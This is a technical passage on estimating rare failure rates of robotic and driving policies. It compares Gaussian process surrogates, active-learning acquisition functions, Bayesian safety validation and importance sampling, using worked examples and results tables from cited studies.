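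Testers usually choose v and ℓ by maximum likelihood, finding the values that make the observed margins most probable. They can compare kernels by cross-validation, leaving out some runs and checking how well the rest predict them. Sorokin and Rao (2023) caution in *Credible Intervals for Probability of Failure with Gaussian Processes* that their results depend heavily on the kernel, the prior mean and the settings of both.

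### Fitting, running and refitting

Active learning means letting the surrogate guide the choice of the next run. Moustapha, Marelli and Sudret (2021), in *Active learning for structural reliability*, found that most published methods follow the same loop:

1. Run a small set of starts spread over the input space.
2. Fit the surrogate to all the runs so far.
3. Estimate the failure rate from the surrogate.
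4. Stop if the estimate seems accurate enough.
5. Otherwise, choose another start with the acquisition function, run it, and return to step 2.

Bect and colleagues mention a rule of thumb of ten initial runs per input, but note that the best number is largely an open question.

For the leaning robot, a surrogate takes three runs instead of the 12 needed for halving, because each run measures how close the robot came to falling as well as whether it fell. Suppose the robot's margin is g(x) = (3.719 − x)/2, and the tester uses a squared exponential kernel with v = 1 and ℓ = 2. Runs at x = 2 and x = 5 give margins of 0.86 and −0.64. The posterior mean then crosses zero at x = 3.70, with a standard deviation of 0.37 there. A third run at 3.70 gives a margin of 0.01, which moves the crossing to 3.715. The resulting failure rate is 1.5% too high. However, the margin in this example is a straight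 line, which is unusually easy to learn.

To estimate the failure rate, the tester draws many starts from the operating distribution and evaluates the surrogate at each, without running any episodes. Sorokin and Rao use about a million starts. The estimate is either the share of starts with a predicted margin of zero or less, or the predicted chance of failure, Φ(−m(x)/σ(x)), averaged over the starts. Bect and colleagues show that the average has the smallest expected squared error if the Gaussian process describes the margin correctly.

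After the three runs, the count gives a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000, while the average gives 17%. They differ because the tester has not yet tried upright or backward-leaning starts, which are common in real use. For strong backward leans, the predicted margin is barely above zero and its standard deviation is close to 1, so the predicted chance of a fall is almost one half. The count classes all upright and backward-leaning starts as safe, which is correct, but the runs so far provide little evidence for it. The tester needs more runs from ordinary starts, even though none of them will end in a fall.

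Random sampling also introduces some error. When p is 10⁻⁴, a million independent starts contain about 100 failures, so the estimate has a relative error of about 10% even if the surrogate is perfect. Moustapha and colleagues recommend running subset simulation on the surrogate with unusually large samples, such as 100,000 per stage, since each evaluation takes little compute. This removes nearly all the sampling error, but any error in the surrogate's boundary remains.

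Fully refitting the surrogate takes computing time proportional to the cube of the number of runs, so a refit after 1,000 runs takes about 1,000 times as long as one after 100. This matters little if an episode takes minutes, but if episodes are fast, refitting can use up the time saved by running fewer of them.

### Choosing the next run

One simple rule is to run the start with the largest standard deviation. This gradually makes the surrogate accurate everywhere, but the failure rate depends only on whether each margin is above or below zero. In the example, the margin at x = 0 is 1.86, so an error of 0.5 there would not affect p. At the threshold, an error of 0.005 would move the boundary by 0.01 and change p by 4%. Li and Wang point out that a surrogate can be accurate overall and still estimate the failure rate poorly if many starts lie where it predicts the wrong sign.

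AK-MCS, short for active Kriging Monte Carlo simulation, looks for these doubtful starts. The method dates from 2011 and is the basis of many later ones. It ranks starts by the distance of the predicted margin from zero, measured in standard deviations:

U(x) = |m(x)| / σ(x)

The probability that the surrogate has the wrong sign at x is Φ(−U(x)). AK-MCS draws a large pool of starts from the operating distribution, evaluates U for each, and runs the policy from the start with the smallest U. A small U can mean that the start is near the predicted boundary or that there are no runs nearby. After three runs in the example, U is smallest at extreme backward leans, so AK-MCS would run one of those next.

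The method stops when U exceeds 2 for every start in the pool, so the chance of a wrong sign is below 2.28% for each one. Moustapha and colleagues describe this rule as extremely conservative, because it often adds runs that the estimate doesn't need. Some later methods stop once only a small proportion of the pool has a U of 2 or less.

However, the rule does not directly limit the error in the estimate of a small failure rate. Suppose 100 starts in a pool of a million lead to failure. If U were just above 2 for all the others, the surrogate would misclassify about 22,800 of them on average, more than 200 times the number of real failures. The rule works in practice because most safe starts have a much larger U.

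Another approach is to monitor the estimate itself. In their benchmark, Moustapha and colleagues calculate the failure rate twice, once with every margin lowered by two standard deviations and once with every margin raised by two. They convert each rate p to a reliability index β, defined by p = Φ(−β), and one of their rules stops when the two indices differ by no more than 1% three times in a row. This rule is less strict than it sounds, because when p is 10⁻⁴, a 1% difference in β corresponds to a difference of about 15% in p.

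Expected feasibility, an acquisition function from 2008, favours starts whose margin is likely to lie within a small distance ε of zero:

EFF(x) = E[max(ε − |g(x)|, 0)]

The average is over the surrogate's bell curve for g(x) and has an exact formula, so it takes about as little computation as U. Efficient global reliability analysis, the method that introduced EFF, uses an optimizer to search the whole input space for the highest EFF and stops when that value falls below 0.001. Because EFF has the same units as the margin, measuring head height in centimetres instead of metres would change when the method stops.

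Neither formula takes account of how common a start is in real use. If the surrogate were equally uncertain about leans of 3.7 and 6, U would rank them equally, although the first is about 70,000 times as common as the second. Stepwise uncertainty reduction, which Bect and colleagues developed, includes this difference. Let τ(x′) be the chance that the surrogate has the wrong sign at x′ after one more run. The method chooses the next start x to minimize the expected total:

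J(x) = E[∫ τ(x′) r(x′) dx′ | next run at x]

The expectation is over the possible results of that run, and r is the density in real use. The integral also counts the information a run provides about nearby starts, so the best choice may be a start in the middle of an uncertain region rather than the single most uncertain one. Bect and colleagues derive this criterion and three variants from upper bounds on the expected squared error of the estimated failure rate. They plan only one run ahead, because planning all the remaining runs together would take far too much computation.

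Looking even one run ahead takes a lot of computation. For each candidate start, Bect and colleagues consider 12 possible results and, for each result, recalculate the chance of a wrong sign at every start in the pool. With a pool of 10,000, this takes 1.2 billion calculations per choice. Limiting both the candidates and the recalculation to the 200 starts whose sign is most uncertain reduces this to 480,000, and they report that it has almost no effect on performance.

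| Acquisition function | Where it places the next run | Computation for each choice |
|---|---|---|
| Largest standard deviation | Where there are few runs nearby | One prediction per candidate |
| U, in AK-MCS | Where the predicted sign is most doubtful | One prediction per candidate |
| Expected feasibility | Where the margin is most likely to be close to zero | One prediction per candidate, often with a search by an optimizer |
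| Stepwise uncertainty reduction | Where a run should most reduce misclassification in real use | A new set of predictions for each candidate and possible result |

These rules normally choose one start at a time, which wastes time if the tester can run many episodes in parallel. Sorokin and Rao instead draw a random batch of starts, choosing each with probability proportional to its current chance of a wrong sign. They tested this on benchmark problems, where they also derived credible intervals. The failure rates in those problems ranged from 0.7% to 50%, so the tests do not show how well the method works for rarer failures.

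AK-MCS also has trouble with very rare failures. If p is below one in a million, a pool of a million starts will often contain no failures, and the method may never try a start beyond the boundary. Moustapha and colleagues therefore take the candidates from subset simulation or importance sampling on the surrogate. They compared 39 combinations of surrogate, sampling method, acquisition function and stopping rule on 20 problems, with failure rates from 3% down to about 1 in 8 million, and concluded that combining surrogates with these advanced sampling methods is important for efficiency. Eighteen of the problems were mathematical formulas and the other two were models of a truss, so the benchmark provides little evidence about the more irregular boundaries that a neural-network policy may have.

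### Bayesian safety validation for yes-or-no outcomes

Many tests record only whether the system failed, so they provide no margin to model. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues developed a method for this case in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*. They give each run the value y = 1 if it failed and y = 0 if it succeeded. A Gaussian process fitted directly to these values could predict a failure probability below 0 or above 1, so they first convert them to log-odds, also called logits:

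z = (1/s) · log(y_ε / (1 − y_ε))

Here y_ε is 1 − ε for a failure and ε for a success, which keeps the logarithm finite, and s controls the steepness of the conversion. For example, with ε = 0.01 and s = 1, a failure becomes 4.6 and a success becomes −4.6. The Gaussian process predicts z at new starts, and the reverse conversion turns each prediction into a number f(x) between 0 and 1. Before any runs, the mean of z is 0, which corresponds to a 50% chance of failure. The predicted boundary is where f(x) = 0.5.

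A success that nearly failed and an easy success both become −4.6, so this surrogate gets less information from each run than one fitted to a margin. A success and a nearby failure have equal and opposite values, so the predicted boundary falls about halfway between them. A run there roughly halves the gap, much like the search for a single threshold. The surrogate uses a Matérn 1/2 kernel, which suits outcomes that change abruptly at a boundary.

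In each iteration, the method makes three runs, each with its own acquisition function:

1. **Exploration** runs the start that maximizes σ(x) · r(x)^(1/(αt)), where t is the iteration number and α is a constant. Early on, this favours uncertain starts that are common in real use. As t grows, the exponent shrinks and the method also explores rare starts.
2. **Boundary refinement** maximizes (f(x)(1 − f(x)) + 0.1σ(x)) · r(x)^(1/(αt)). The product f(x)(1 − f(x)) is largest at the predicted boundary.
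3. **Failure sampling** draws a start at random from the region where f(x) + 0.1σ(x) is at least 0.5, favouring starts that are common in real use. This approximates the perfect proposal for importance sampling, which draws only failures.

To estimate the failure rate of a system with two inputs, Moss and colleagues evaluate the surrogate on a grid of 500 × 500 starts. They add up the real-use densities of the grid points with f(x) ≥ 0.5 and divide by the total over the whole grid. This takes 250,000 cheap predictions, but a third input would raise the number to 125 million. (They also tried a random decision problem, with importance weights on real runs instead of the grid.)

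### Tests with two inputs

Moss and colleagues tested the method on three artificial problems with known failure regions. One has a single curved region, another has two squares, and the third has three rounded regions. For comparison, they fitted the same Gaussian process to runs chosen without using earlier outcomes. Latin hypercube and Sobol designs spread these runs evenly over the input space, while uniform sampling places them at random. The table shows relative errors after 999 runs, averaged over three repetitions.

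| Failure region | Bayesian safety validation | Uniform sampling | Latin hypercube | Sobol sequence | Regular grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One curved region | 0.7% | 26% | 45% | 51% | 58% |
| Two squares | 0.7% | 17% | 24% | 27% | 26% |
| Three rounded regions | 0.1% | 4.9% | 10% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

The advantage was large for the first two problems. In the third, the failure regions lie close to the most common inputs, and a regular grid worked nearly as well. Plain Monte Carlo produced no estimate for the curved region even with 252,500 runs.

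Moss and colleagues ran a second experiment to measure what each acquisition function contributes. They tested every combination of these functions on the two squares, with 90 runs in total and five repetitions.

| Acquisition functions | Relative error of the failure rate | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 4.4% | 4% |
| Boundary refinement | 94% | 41% |
| Failure sampling | 22% | 71% |
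| Exploration and boundary refinement | 18% | 19% |
| Exploration and failure sampling | 10% | 32% |
| Boundary refinement and failure sampling | 25% | 44% |
| All three | 3.6% | 30% |

Exploration alone estimated the failure rate nearly as well as all three functions together, and five repetitions are too few to establish that the difference is real. But the full combination found seven times as many failures, and the most probable one was about eight times as probable as the most probable one found by exploration alone. Boundary refinement alone did badly because it tends to refine the edge of one failure region without looking for others.

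Exploration chooses starts without using the outcomes of earlier runs. The formula for σ²(x) contains the positions of those runs but not their results, and Moss and colleagues kept the kernel settings fixed, so a tester could have chosen all 90 starts before running any of them. Surprisingly, exploration still had a smaller error with 90 runs than the evenly spread designs had with 999. The most likely explanation is that exploration favours starts that are common in real use, while the evenly spread designs use most of their runs on starts that hardly affect the failure rate. On this problem, much of the reduction in runs seems to come from this weighting rather than from learning where the boundary lies.

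Moss and colleagues also applied the method to a neural network that finds the runway in camera images for an autonomous aircraft landing system. A flight simulator produced the images from two inputs, the distance to the runway and the approach angle. A run counted as a failure if the network did not find the runway. Of 999 runs, 571 were failures, compared with about six expected from plain Monte Carlo. The failures formed several separate regions, and the estimated failure rate settled at 0.0058 after just over 400 runs.

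Nobody knows the true failure rate of this detector, so the experiment does not show how accurate the estimate is. Estimating the rate by simply counting failures, with a relative error of 10%, would take about 17,000 runs. That may be feasible for a network that processes only one simulated image per run, but Moss and colleagues do not report such a count. They chose the distributions of distance and angle by hand, and suggest learning them from flight data. The inputs did not include weather, time of day or the choice of airport, so the estimate does not include failures that arise when those conditions change.

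## Gaussian processes on policies with random outcomes and many inputs

A runway detector always gives the same answer for the same image, but a policy in a random environment can succeed on one run and fail on another from the same start. For example, a robot may recover from a lean in still air and fall from the same lean when a gust hits. Each start x therefore has a probability of failure, f(x), and the failure rate p is the average of f over the operating distribution. A Gaussian process can still model such a policy, but it needs more runs, and some of the usual calculations give wrong answers.

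### Starts that only sometimes fail

With fixed outcomes, the tester finds the boundary between failing and safe starts and adds up the probability on the failing side. This may not work with random outcomes, because there may be no starts that usually fail. Suppose again that 1% of the robot's starts are deep leans, which end in a fall once in 1,000 runs. No start fails half the time or more, so a tester who counts the starts with f(x) ≥ 0.5 gets a failure rate of zero, even if the surrogate is perfect.

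Averaging f(x) over the starts avoids this error, but the surrogate must then predict small probabilities accurately. Two runs from the same deep lean can end differently, and an ordinary Gaussian process can't pass through both outcomes. (The matrix K then has two identical rows and no inverse.) The usual remedy adds a noise variance σₙ² to the diagonal of K, where I is the identity matrix:

m(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σₙ² I)⁻¹ y

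The posterior mean now averages the outcomes of nearby runs instead of passing through each one.

With yes-or-no outcomes, a Gaussian process can average the wrong quantity. The method in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* averages log-odds, such as 4.6 for a failure and −4.6 for a success. For a start that fails 10% of the time, these values average −3.7, which converts back to a failure chance of 1.5%. For a start that fails once in 1,000 runs, the estimate is about 1 in 11,000. More runs don't correct this, because averaging log-odds and converting the result back to a probability doesn't give the average failure rate.

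A hundred runs are also too few. Nine times out of ten, a hundred runs from deep leans include no falls, and a surrogate fitted to a hundred successes can't distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 10,000.

A continuous failure score gives more information per run. Pires and colleagues model each observed margin as a smooth function of the start plus Gaussian noise of constant variance, and estimate that variance together with the kernel settings. They aim to estimate the failure rate without the noise, which is the right target when the noise comes from measurement or numerical error. In that case, plain Monte Carlo converges to the wrong number.

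For a policy, though, gusts are part of real use, so the failure rate should include them. Suppose the margin follows a bell curve across starts, with a mean 3.719 standard deviations above zero, which gives a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Noise with half that standard deviation raises the rate to 4.4 in 10,000. A tester who smooths away the gusts and counts the starts with m(x) ≤ 0 would report the lower figure. To estimate p, the tester has to put the noise back, by averaging this chance of failure over the starts:

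Φ(−m(x) / √(σ²(x) + σₙ²))

The correction works only if the noise follows a bell curve. Suppose that from one start, the robot's lowest head height is 1.2 m in 999 runs out of 1,000, and 0.2 m in the other, when a gust knocks the robot over. The noise then has a standard deviation of about 3 cm. If a fall means a head height below 0.7 m, the mean is almost 16 standard deviations above the threshold, so the formula gives a failure chance of practically zero instead of 1 in 1,000. Pires and colleagues tested their method on standard benchmark functions and a model of a structural frame, which do not include this kind of sudden collapse.

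### The LightDark experiment

Moss and colleagues tested Bayesian safety validation on one system with random outcomes, a standard decision problem called LightDark. An agent moves up or down a line in steps of one unit and should stop within one unit of the origin. It observes its position with noise that depends on its distance from a light at position 10, so it may have to move away from its goal to find out where it is. The only input is the starting position, which follows a bell curve centred on 2. In the rare-failure version, a run fails if the agent never stops.

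Plain Monte Carlo gave a failure rate of 0.041% from 100,000 runs. The runs that Bayesian safety validation chose failed about 9% of the time, or about 220 times as often. Moss and colleagues report that the resulting estimate of the failure rate was stable and varied less than the plain Monte Carlo estimate.

The reference rate is based on only about 41 failures. Its relative standard error is 1/√41, or about 16%, and a 95% interval runs from 2.9 to 5.6 in 10,000. Agreement with this reference can rule out a large error but not a moderate one. The comparison covers up to about 25,000 runs, which would contain about ten failures. A plain count would then have a relative error of about 31%, so an estimate can vary less than a plain count and still be rough.

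In a second version, stopping in the wrong place also counted as a failure, and the failure rate was 15%. Of the chosen runs, 41% failed, but the estimate was only comparable to one from a plain count.

The LightDark estimate also doesn't come from the surrogate's predictions. The surrogate only helps to choose the runs. For systems with random outcomes, Moss and colleagues turn their acquisition functions into probability distributions, so that they draw each start at random, with high-scoring starts more likely, instead of always taking the best one. Each start x then has a known importance weight w(x). With y = 1 for a failure and y = 0 for a success, the estimate is

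p ≈ Σ w(xᵢ) yᵢ / Σ w(xᵢ)

Dividing by the sum of the weights, instead of the number of runs, causes a small bias that vanishes as the number of runs grows. Otherwise the method is importance sampling over starting conditions, with a Gaussian process as the failure predictor. Bad predictions therefore add noise to the estimate but no lasting bias.

### Jumps and undefined scores

Contact and collision can make a score jump even when outcomes aren't random. For example, a robot may keep its head high by just getting a foot down, but fall to the floor if it leans slightly further.

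Suppose runs at leans of 3.7 and 3.8 give margins of 1 and −0.5. Under the squared exponential kernel from the earlier leaning example (v = 1, ℓ = 2), these margins should differ by about 0.05, but they differ by 1.5, which is 30 times as much. Fitting the length scale by maximum likelihood would therefore give a much shorter one. At ℓ = 0.1, a difference of 1.5 is less than two standard deviations, but each run is informative only about leans within a few tenths of its own. Predictions become uncertain everywhere else, even where the margin is smooth, so the tester needs runs throughout the input space.

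*An Active Learning Reliability Method for Systems with Partially Defined Performance Functions* (Sadeghi, Mueller and Redford, 2022) studies a jump caused by how the score is defined. A self-driving car waits at a T-junction to join a main road, and the score is based on how close it comes to an approaching car. If the self-driving car decides not to join, this distance is undefined. Waiting is not a failure, so the tester could fill in an arbitrary safe value, but that would create a jump in the score between runs where the car joins and runs where it waits.

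Instead, they use two Gaussian processes. One predicts the chance that the score is defined, and the other predicts the score from the runs in which it is. The chance of failure at x is the product

P(defined at x) × P(score below 0 at x, if defined)

An adapted version of AK-MCS then runs the start whose predicted class, failure or not, is most doubtful.

At the T-junction, where the true failure rate was 3.82%, this method stopped after an average of 81 runs with an estimate of 3.8%. Filling in a safe value gave 3.7%, but the length scale became so short that the method didn't meet its stopping rule within the limit of 150 further runs. A third version, which learned only whether each run had failed, gave 3.5% and didn't meet the rule either.

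The version with filled-in values made a more serious error on an artificial problem with one input. It stopped early and estimated a failure rate of 1.9%, when the true rate was 3.7%. The failures in this problem lie in two separate intervals, with probabilities of about 1.9% and 1.8%, so this version almost certainly found one and missed the other. The version with two Gaussian processes estimated 3.6%.

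Both problems have at most two inputs and failure rates near 4%, so neither tests the method on rare failures. The method also separates only defined scores from undefined ones. If the robot's head height jumps when a foot slips, the score is defined on both sides of the jump, which the second Gaussian process still has to fit.

### The number of inputs

A tester can remove the randomness from outcomes by treating every disturbance as an input. But the number of inputs is then the number of steps times the number of disturbance values per step. The F-16 test described earlier had 1,200 inputs, and a humanoid with separate noise on 21 joints for 300 steps would have 6,300.

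With so many inputs, random runs are all about equally far apart. If each of d inputs follows a standard normal distribution, the squared distance between two runs averages 2d. At that distance, a squared exponential kernel with v = 1 and ℓ = 2 equals exp(−d/4), which is 0.6 for two inputs, 0.05 for 12 and about 10⁻¹³⁰ for 1,200. With 1,200 inputs, observing one run therefore doesn't help the Gaussian process predict the outcome of another.

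A longer length scale restores the correlation but makes it nearly the same for every pair of points. With 1,200 inputs, almost all distances lie between 46 and 52. If ℓ is 49, the kernel is close to 0.6 for almost every pair, and the surrogate can fit only broad trends. Even a linear trend in 1,200 inputs has 1,201 coefficients, so determining them takes at least 1,201 runs without further assumptions.

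The computation needed for fitting grows with the cube of the number of runs, which Moss and colleagues name as the practical limit on how thoroughly their method can explore. With 25,000 runs, the matrix K alone takes up about 5 gigabytes. Approximations that impose a simpler structure on K make fitting faster, but they don't supply the missing information about 1,200 inputs.

The tester usually has to summarize the inputs instead. In *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling*, a 2024 study from the self-driving car company Waymo, Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues describe each recorded traffic situation with 512 numbers from a neural network and compress these to 12 before fitting. The discarded detail adds to the apparent randomness of the outcomes, because situations with the same 12 numbers can end differently.

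### Combining cheap and costly simulators

A cheap, inaccurate simulator can show roughly where failures lie, which leaves the costly one to correct the details. Gong, Feng and Pan (2022), in *An adaptive multi-fidelity sampling framework for safety analysis*, model the costly result as the cheap result plus a correction:

g_costly(x) = g_cheap(x) + d(x)

Each of the two terms on the right has its own Gaussian process. For every possible next run, the method calculates how much the run should reduce a bound on the uncertainty of the failure rate, then divides that reduction by the run's cost. It picks the start and the simulator with the highest ratio.

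They tested this on cut-ins, where another car moves in ahead of the tested car. The tested car's speed follows a standard car-following formula. The two inputs are the gap between the cars and the rate at which it changes, and their probabilities come from 414,770 recorded cut-ins. A run fails if the gap falls below 3 m, which happens in 1.49 of every 1,000 cut-ins. The most detailed simulator calculates the motion in steps of 0.2 seconds, and the others use longer steps to reduce computation. In the table, one run of the most detailed simulator counts as one unit of computation, and the last column gives the total computation at which about 70% of repetitions were within 10% of the true rate.

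| Time step of the cheap simulator | Cost of one cheap run | Failure rate from the cheap simulator alone | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cheap simulator | – | – | 82 |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.4 | 8% too low | 42 |
| 1 second | 0.2 | 19% too low | 38 |
| 2 seconds | 0.1 | 25% too low | 39 |
| 5 seconds | 0.04 | 217% too high | More than 60 |

A low-fidelity simulator with an error of 25% still halved the compute needed, because the high-fidelity runs corrected its errors near the boundary. The 5-second simulator produced a region of false accidents, and the first 200 low-fidelity runs made the surrogate inaccurate. The method later used this simulator less, with about four low-fidelity runs for each high-fidelity one, compared with eight for the 2-second simulator.

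Most of the reduction in high-fidelity runs comes from the Gaussian process itself. Even without a low-fidelity simulator, it needs 82 runs, while counting failures directly would need about 72,000 for the same accuracy. But this problem suits a Gaussian process unusually well because it has two inputs, fixed outcomes and a smooth score.

The Waymo study applied the same principle to random outcomes. Sinha and colleagues had 44,911 recorded driving segments and 32 simulated continuations of each. They scored a segment by the 25th percentile of the shortest time to collision across its simulations, and set the failure threshold so that 1% of the segments failed. A reduced evaluation used only five of the simulations, so it took 5/32 as much computation.

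This score removes most of the randomness but changes what the failure rate measures. A segment fails only if about a quarter or more of its simulations have a near-collision, so a segment with a near-collision in just one of 32 simulations counts as safe. The failure rate is therefore the share of very risky segments, which can differ greatly from the chance of a near-collision on a drive.

They chose segments for the surrogate in three batches, which together required the equivalent of 50 full evaluations. They then used the surrogate's predictions as a proposal for importance sampling and evaluated about 2,250 segments in full.

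The estimate had a relative error of about 9%, compared with 37% for the Monte Carlo baseline, so its variance was 16 times smaller. However, a plain count of 2,250 segments should have an error of only about 21%, which would make the reduction in variance closer to a factor of five. The baseline probably did worse than a plain count because it drew segments according to random scores, which adds variance.

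Adding simulations that take less compute helped more with finding failures than with measuring their rate. The sample contained 51% of all failing segments when the surrogate used both kinds of simulation, and 39% when it used only full evaluations. The relative errors in the estimated failure rate were similar, at 9.2% and 9.8% respectively. The method needs a continuous score, and Sinha and colleagues list purely yes-or-no outcomes as a limitation.

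### Neural surrogates for testing policies

Neural networks can learn from long training logs without the computing time of a Gaussian process, which grows with the cube of the number of data points. INDAGO, which Biagiola and Tonella built around a neural failure predictor, found 50% more failures than earlier search methods. Its network predicts a single failure risk for each starting condition and doesn't estimate how uncertain that risk is.

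In *Surrogate Reloaded*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Montero González (2025) replaced this network with a Bayesian neural network. Such a network has a probability distribution for each weight, so repeated predictions for the same start differ, and their spread indicates uncertainty. On a simulated parking policy, a search guided by the Bayesian network found an average of 19.1 failures in 50 episodes, compared with 15.0 for the original network. The failures were also more varied.

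But in a held-out part of the training log, the Bayesian network flagged 31% of the failures at a cut-off of 50%, compared with 48% for the original network. It found more failures in the search because its warnings were right 19% of the time instead of 11%. Missed failures harm an estimate of p more than they harm a search, so the Bayesian network could easily be the worse basis for estimating p.

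*DreamTest* compared Gaussian processes and neural surrogates on three policies with many more inputs than Gong and colleagues' driving example. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the share of real failures among the starts that a surrogate ranks as riskiest, averaged over cut-offs. Ranking the starts at random would give an area equal to the failure rate.

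| Task | Inputs | Random ranking | Gaussian process | Plain neural network | World model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 24 | 0.014 | 0.048 | 0.061 | 0.120 |
| Humanoid | 47 | 0.066 | 0.148 | 0.149 | 0.198 |
| Driving from camera images | 24 | 0.128 | 0.247 | 0.235 | 0.422 |

The Gaussian process did about as well as the plain neural network on two of the three tasks, although it learned from at most 3,000 logged episodes. The difficulty of predicting failures from so many inputs is therefore not limited to Gaussian processes. The world model did better, probably because it learned from every step of the logged episodes, while the other surrogates used only the start and the outcome. Most of the starts it ranked as risky still did not lead to failure.

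All of these neural tools, including the more varied search in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, find failures but don't estimate how often they occur. The methods of Gong and colleagues and of Sadeghi and colleagues calculate a failure rate from the surrogate's predictions, so errors in those predictions carry over into the estimate. The Waymo method calculates the rate from weighted real runs, as does Bayesian safety validation when outcomes are random. A neural surrogate can also be used this way, as Uesato and colleagues do with their failure predictor.

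*DreamTest* also reran logged starts with the final policy to measure how far a training log misrepresents that policy, and 2% to 10% of the outcomes changed. The proportion looks small only because most starts never fail. For the humanoid, 439 recorded failures became successes and 406 successes became failures, so more than half of the final policy's failures came from starts that the log marked as safe. Some of these changes may be due to chance rather than further training, but either cause makes a single logged outcome a weak guide to a start's risk.

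## Importance sampling and Gaussian processes on the same problem

No published study appears to have run a Gaussian process method and a reinforcement learning estimator on the same policy. Researchers have mostly tested them on different systems. For example, *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (2021) describes a Gaussian process used to find the collision boundary when another car cuts in, and multilevel splitting applied to OpenPilot.

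The nearest comparison comes from Gong and colleagues, who used their cut-in test to compare a Gaussian process with an earlier importance sampling method. When only an actual collision counted as a failure, the Gaussian process needed 83 runs for about 70% of repetitions to land within 10% of the true rate, while the importance sampling method needed 121. Gong and colleagues took the second number from the earlier paper instead of repeating the test. Unlike the Gaussian process, the importance sampling method also needed a simulator that takes little compute and whose result the tester already knew for every starting condition. Since the tested car followed a fixed formula, the comparison provides little evidence about trained policies.

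An older paper, *Towards Affordable On-track Testing for Autonomous Vehicle* (2017), compared kriging estimates with plain Monte Carlo and importance sampling. The kriging model gave a roughly correct probability using only the runs it was fitted to.

The type of outcome also limits which methods researchers can compare. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* rules out the cross-entropy method because that method needs a continuous score and the runway detector gives only a yes-or-no outcome. Population Monte Carlo, which improves a set of proposals over repeated rounds, works with yes-or-no outcomes but often needs many runs.

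Calculation allows a partial comparison of the two methods. The three examples below all have a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000, so simply counting failures takes about a million runs to reach a relative error of 10%. The run counts for the other methods exclude the runs needed to learn a proposal distribution or find the risky starts.

### When one starting variable decides the outcome

In the earlier threshold example, the robot falls exactly when its lean exceeds 3.719 standard deviations. Repeatedly halving the interval that contains the threshold takes nine runs to estimate p to within 10%. Fitting a Gaussian process to a smooth failure score can take fewer.

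Importance sampling needs more runs, even with a good proposal. Suppose the tester draws leans from the usual bell curve, moved so that its centre is at μ. The average squared contribution of a run, divided by p², is then

e^(μ²) · (1 − Φ(3.719 + μ)) / p²

This is smallest at μ = 3.85, where it equals about 5.15. Subtracting 1 gives a relative variance of 4.15 per run, so reaching a 10% error takes about 415 runs.

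The gap widens as the tester asks for more precision. Reducing the error from 10% to 1% takes four more halvings, whereas importance sampling needs 100 times as many runs.

### When a risky start only sometimes leads to failure

Now suppose 1% of the robot's starts are risky, one run in 100 from a risky start ends in a fall, and all other starts are safe. The failure rate is again 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. The best proposal samples only risky starts. Each run then fails with probability 0.01, which gives a relative variance of 0.99/0.01 = 99, so reducing the error to 10% takes 9,900 runs.

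A surrogate can't improve on this, even if it already identifies the risky starts perfectly. The tester can use it to work out that these starts make up 1% of the operating distribution, but not how often they lead to a fall. Measuring that chance to within 10% takes the same 9,900 runs, because a tester who controls only the start can't reduce the variance any further.

Finding the risky starts takes extra runs. Without a training log, a tester needs 10,000 random runs on average to see the first fall. But even an imprecise proposal helps. If half of its runs begin from safe starts by mistake, the test needs 19,900 runs, about 50 times fewer than a plain count.

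A model that assumes something about the randomness can need fewer than 9,900 runs. For example, suppose the robot's lowest head height from a risky start follows a bell curve. The tester can estimate its mean and standard deviation, then calculate the chance that the head drops below the limit. About 2,600 runs give a 10% error. But this approach fails for sudden collapses like the one described earlier.

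### When failure depends on 100 gusts

In the last example, each episode contains 100 gusts. Each gust is strong with probability 1/100, and the robot falls only if three strong gusts come in a row. The failure rate is 9.7 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 10,000.

A Gaussian process over all 100 gust strengths would work poorly here. The three gusts can start at 98 different moments, and each moment corresponds to a different part of the input space. With a standard kernel, observing a fall caused by gusts 10 to 12 barely changes the model's predictions for gusts 50 to 52, so the surrogate would have to learn about each moment separately.

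An adversary that observes the robot can use the same rule at every moment. Suppose it leaves the gust probabilities unchanged until a strong gust arrives, then makes each following gust strong with probability 1/2 until a weak one comes. About a fifth of the runs then end in a fall, and reaching a 10% error takes about 570 runs. A proposal that makes every gust more likely to be strong regardless of the robot's state needs about 60,000 runs to reach the same error at its best setting.

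| What decides the outcome | Plain Monte Carlo | Importance sampling | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One starting variable | 1 million | 415 | 9 or fewer |
| A risky start, then chance | 1 million | 9,900 | 9,900, if it already knows the risky starts |
| A sequence among 100 gusts | 1 million | 570, with a proposal that depends on the state | Impractical over all 100 gusts |

A Gaussian process can sometimes work with many inputs. *Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis* (Yeh, 2026) tested several versions on two smooth functions with 100 inputs and failure rates of 0.17% and 0.35%. One of the functions depends on only two of its inputs. A kernel with a separate length scale for each input can learn to ignore the other 98, and one version met its stopping rule on this function within the limit of about 1,100 runs. In the gust example, every input matters. The tester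 could still use a surrogate after reducing the 100 gusts to one number, the length of the longest series of strong gusts, but would have to know in advance that this is the number that matters.

### A surrogate that supplies the proposal

Surrogates are good at finding risky regions, and weighted runs can estimate a failure rate without relying on the surrogate's accuracy, so several methods combine the two. Many of the methods that Moustapha and colleagues reviewed apply importance sampling only to the surrogate's predictions. The tester has to apply the weights to real runs to correct the surrogate's errors.

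Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, use the same real runs to fit the surrogate and to estimate the failure rate. Their method works like this:

1. Run a few random starts and fit a Gaussian process to their scores.
2. Draw 10 million starts from the operating distribution and calculate the predicted chance of failure for each, without running them.
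3. Build a smooth proposal from these starts, giving the most weight to those with a high predicted chance of failure.
4. Draw five new starts, most of them from this proposal and some from the operating distribution.
5. Run the five starts, refit the Gaussian process, and return to step 2.

Drawing some starts from the operating distribution protects against failure regions that the surrogate has missed. The share of such starts shrinks over time, but slowly enough that the method would eventually explore everywhere.

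To estimate the failure rate, let c(x) be the real outcome and ĉ(x) the surrogate's prediction, each equal to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate has two parts:

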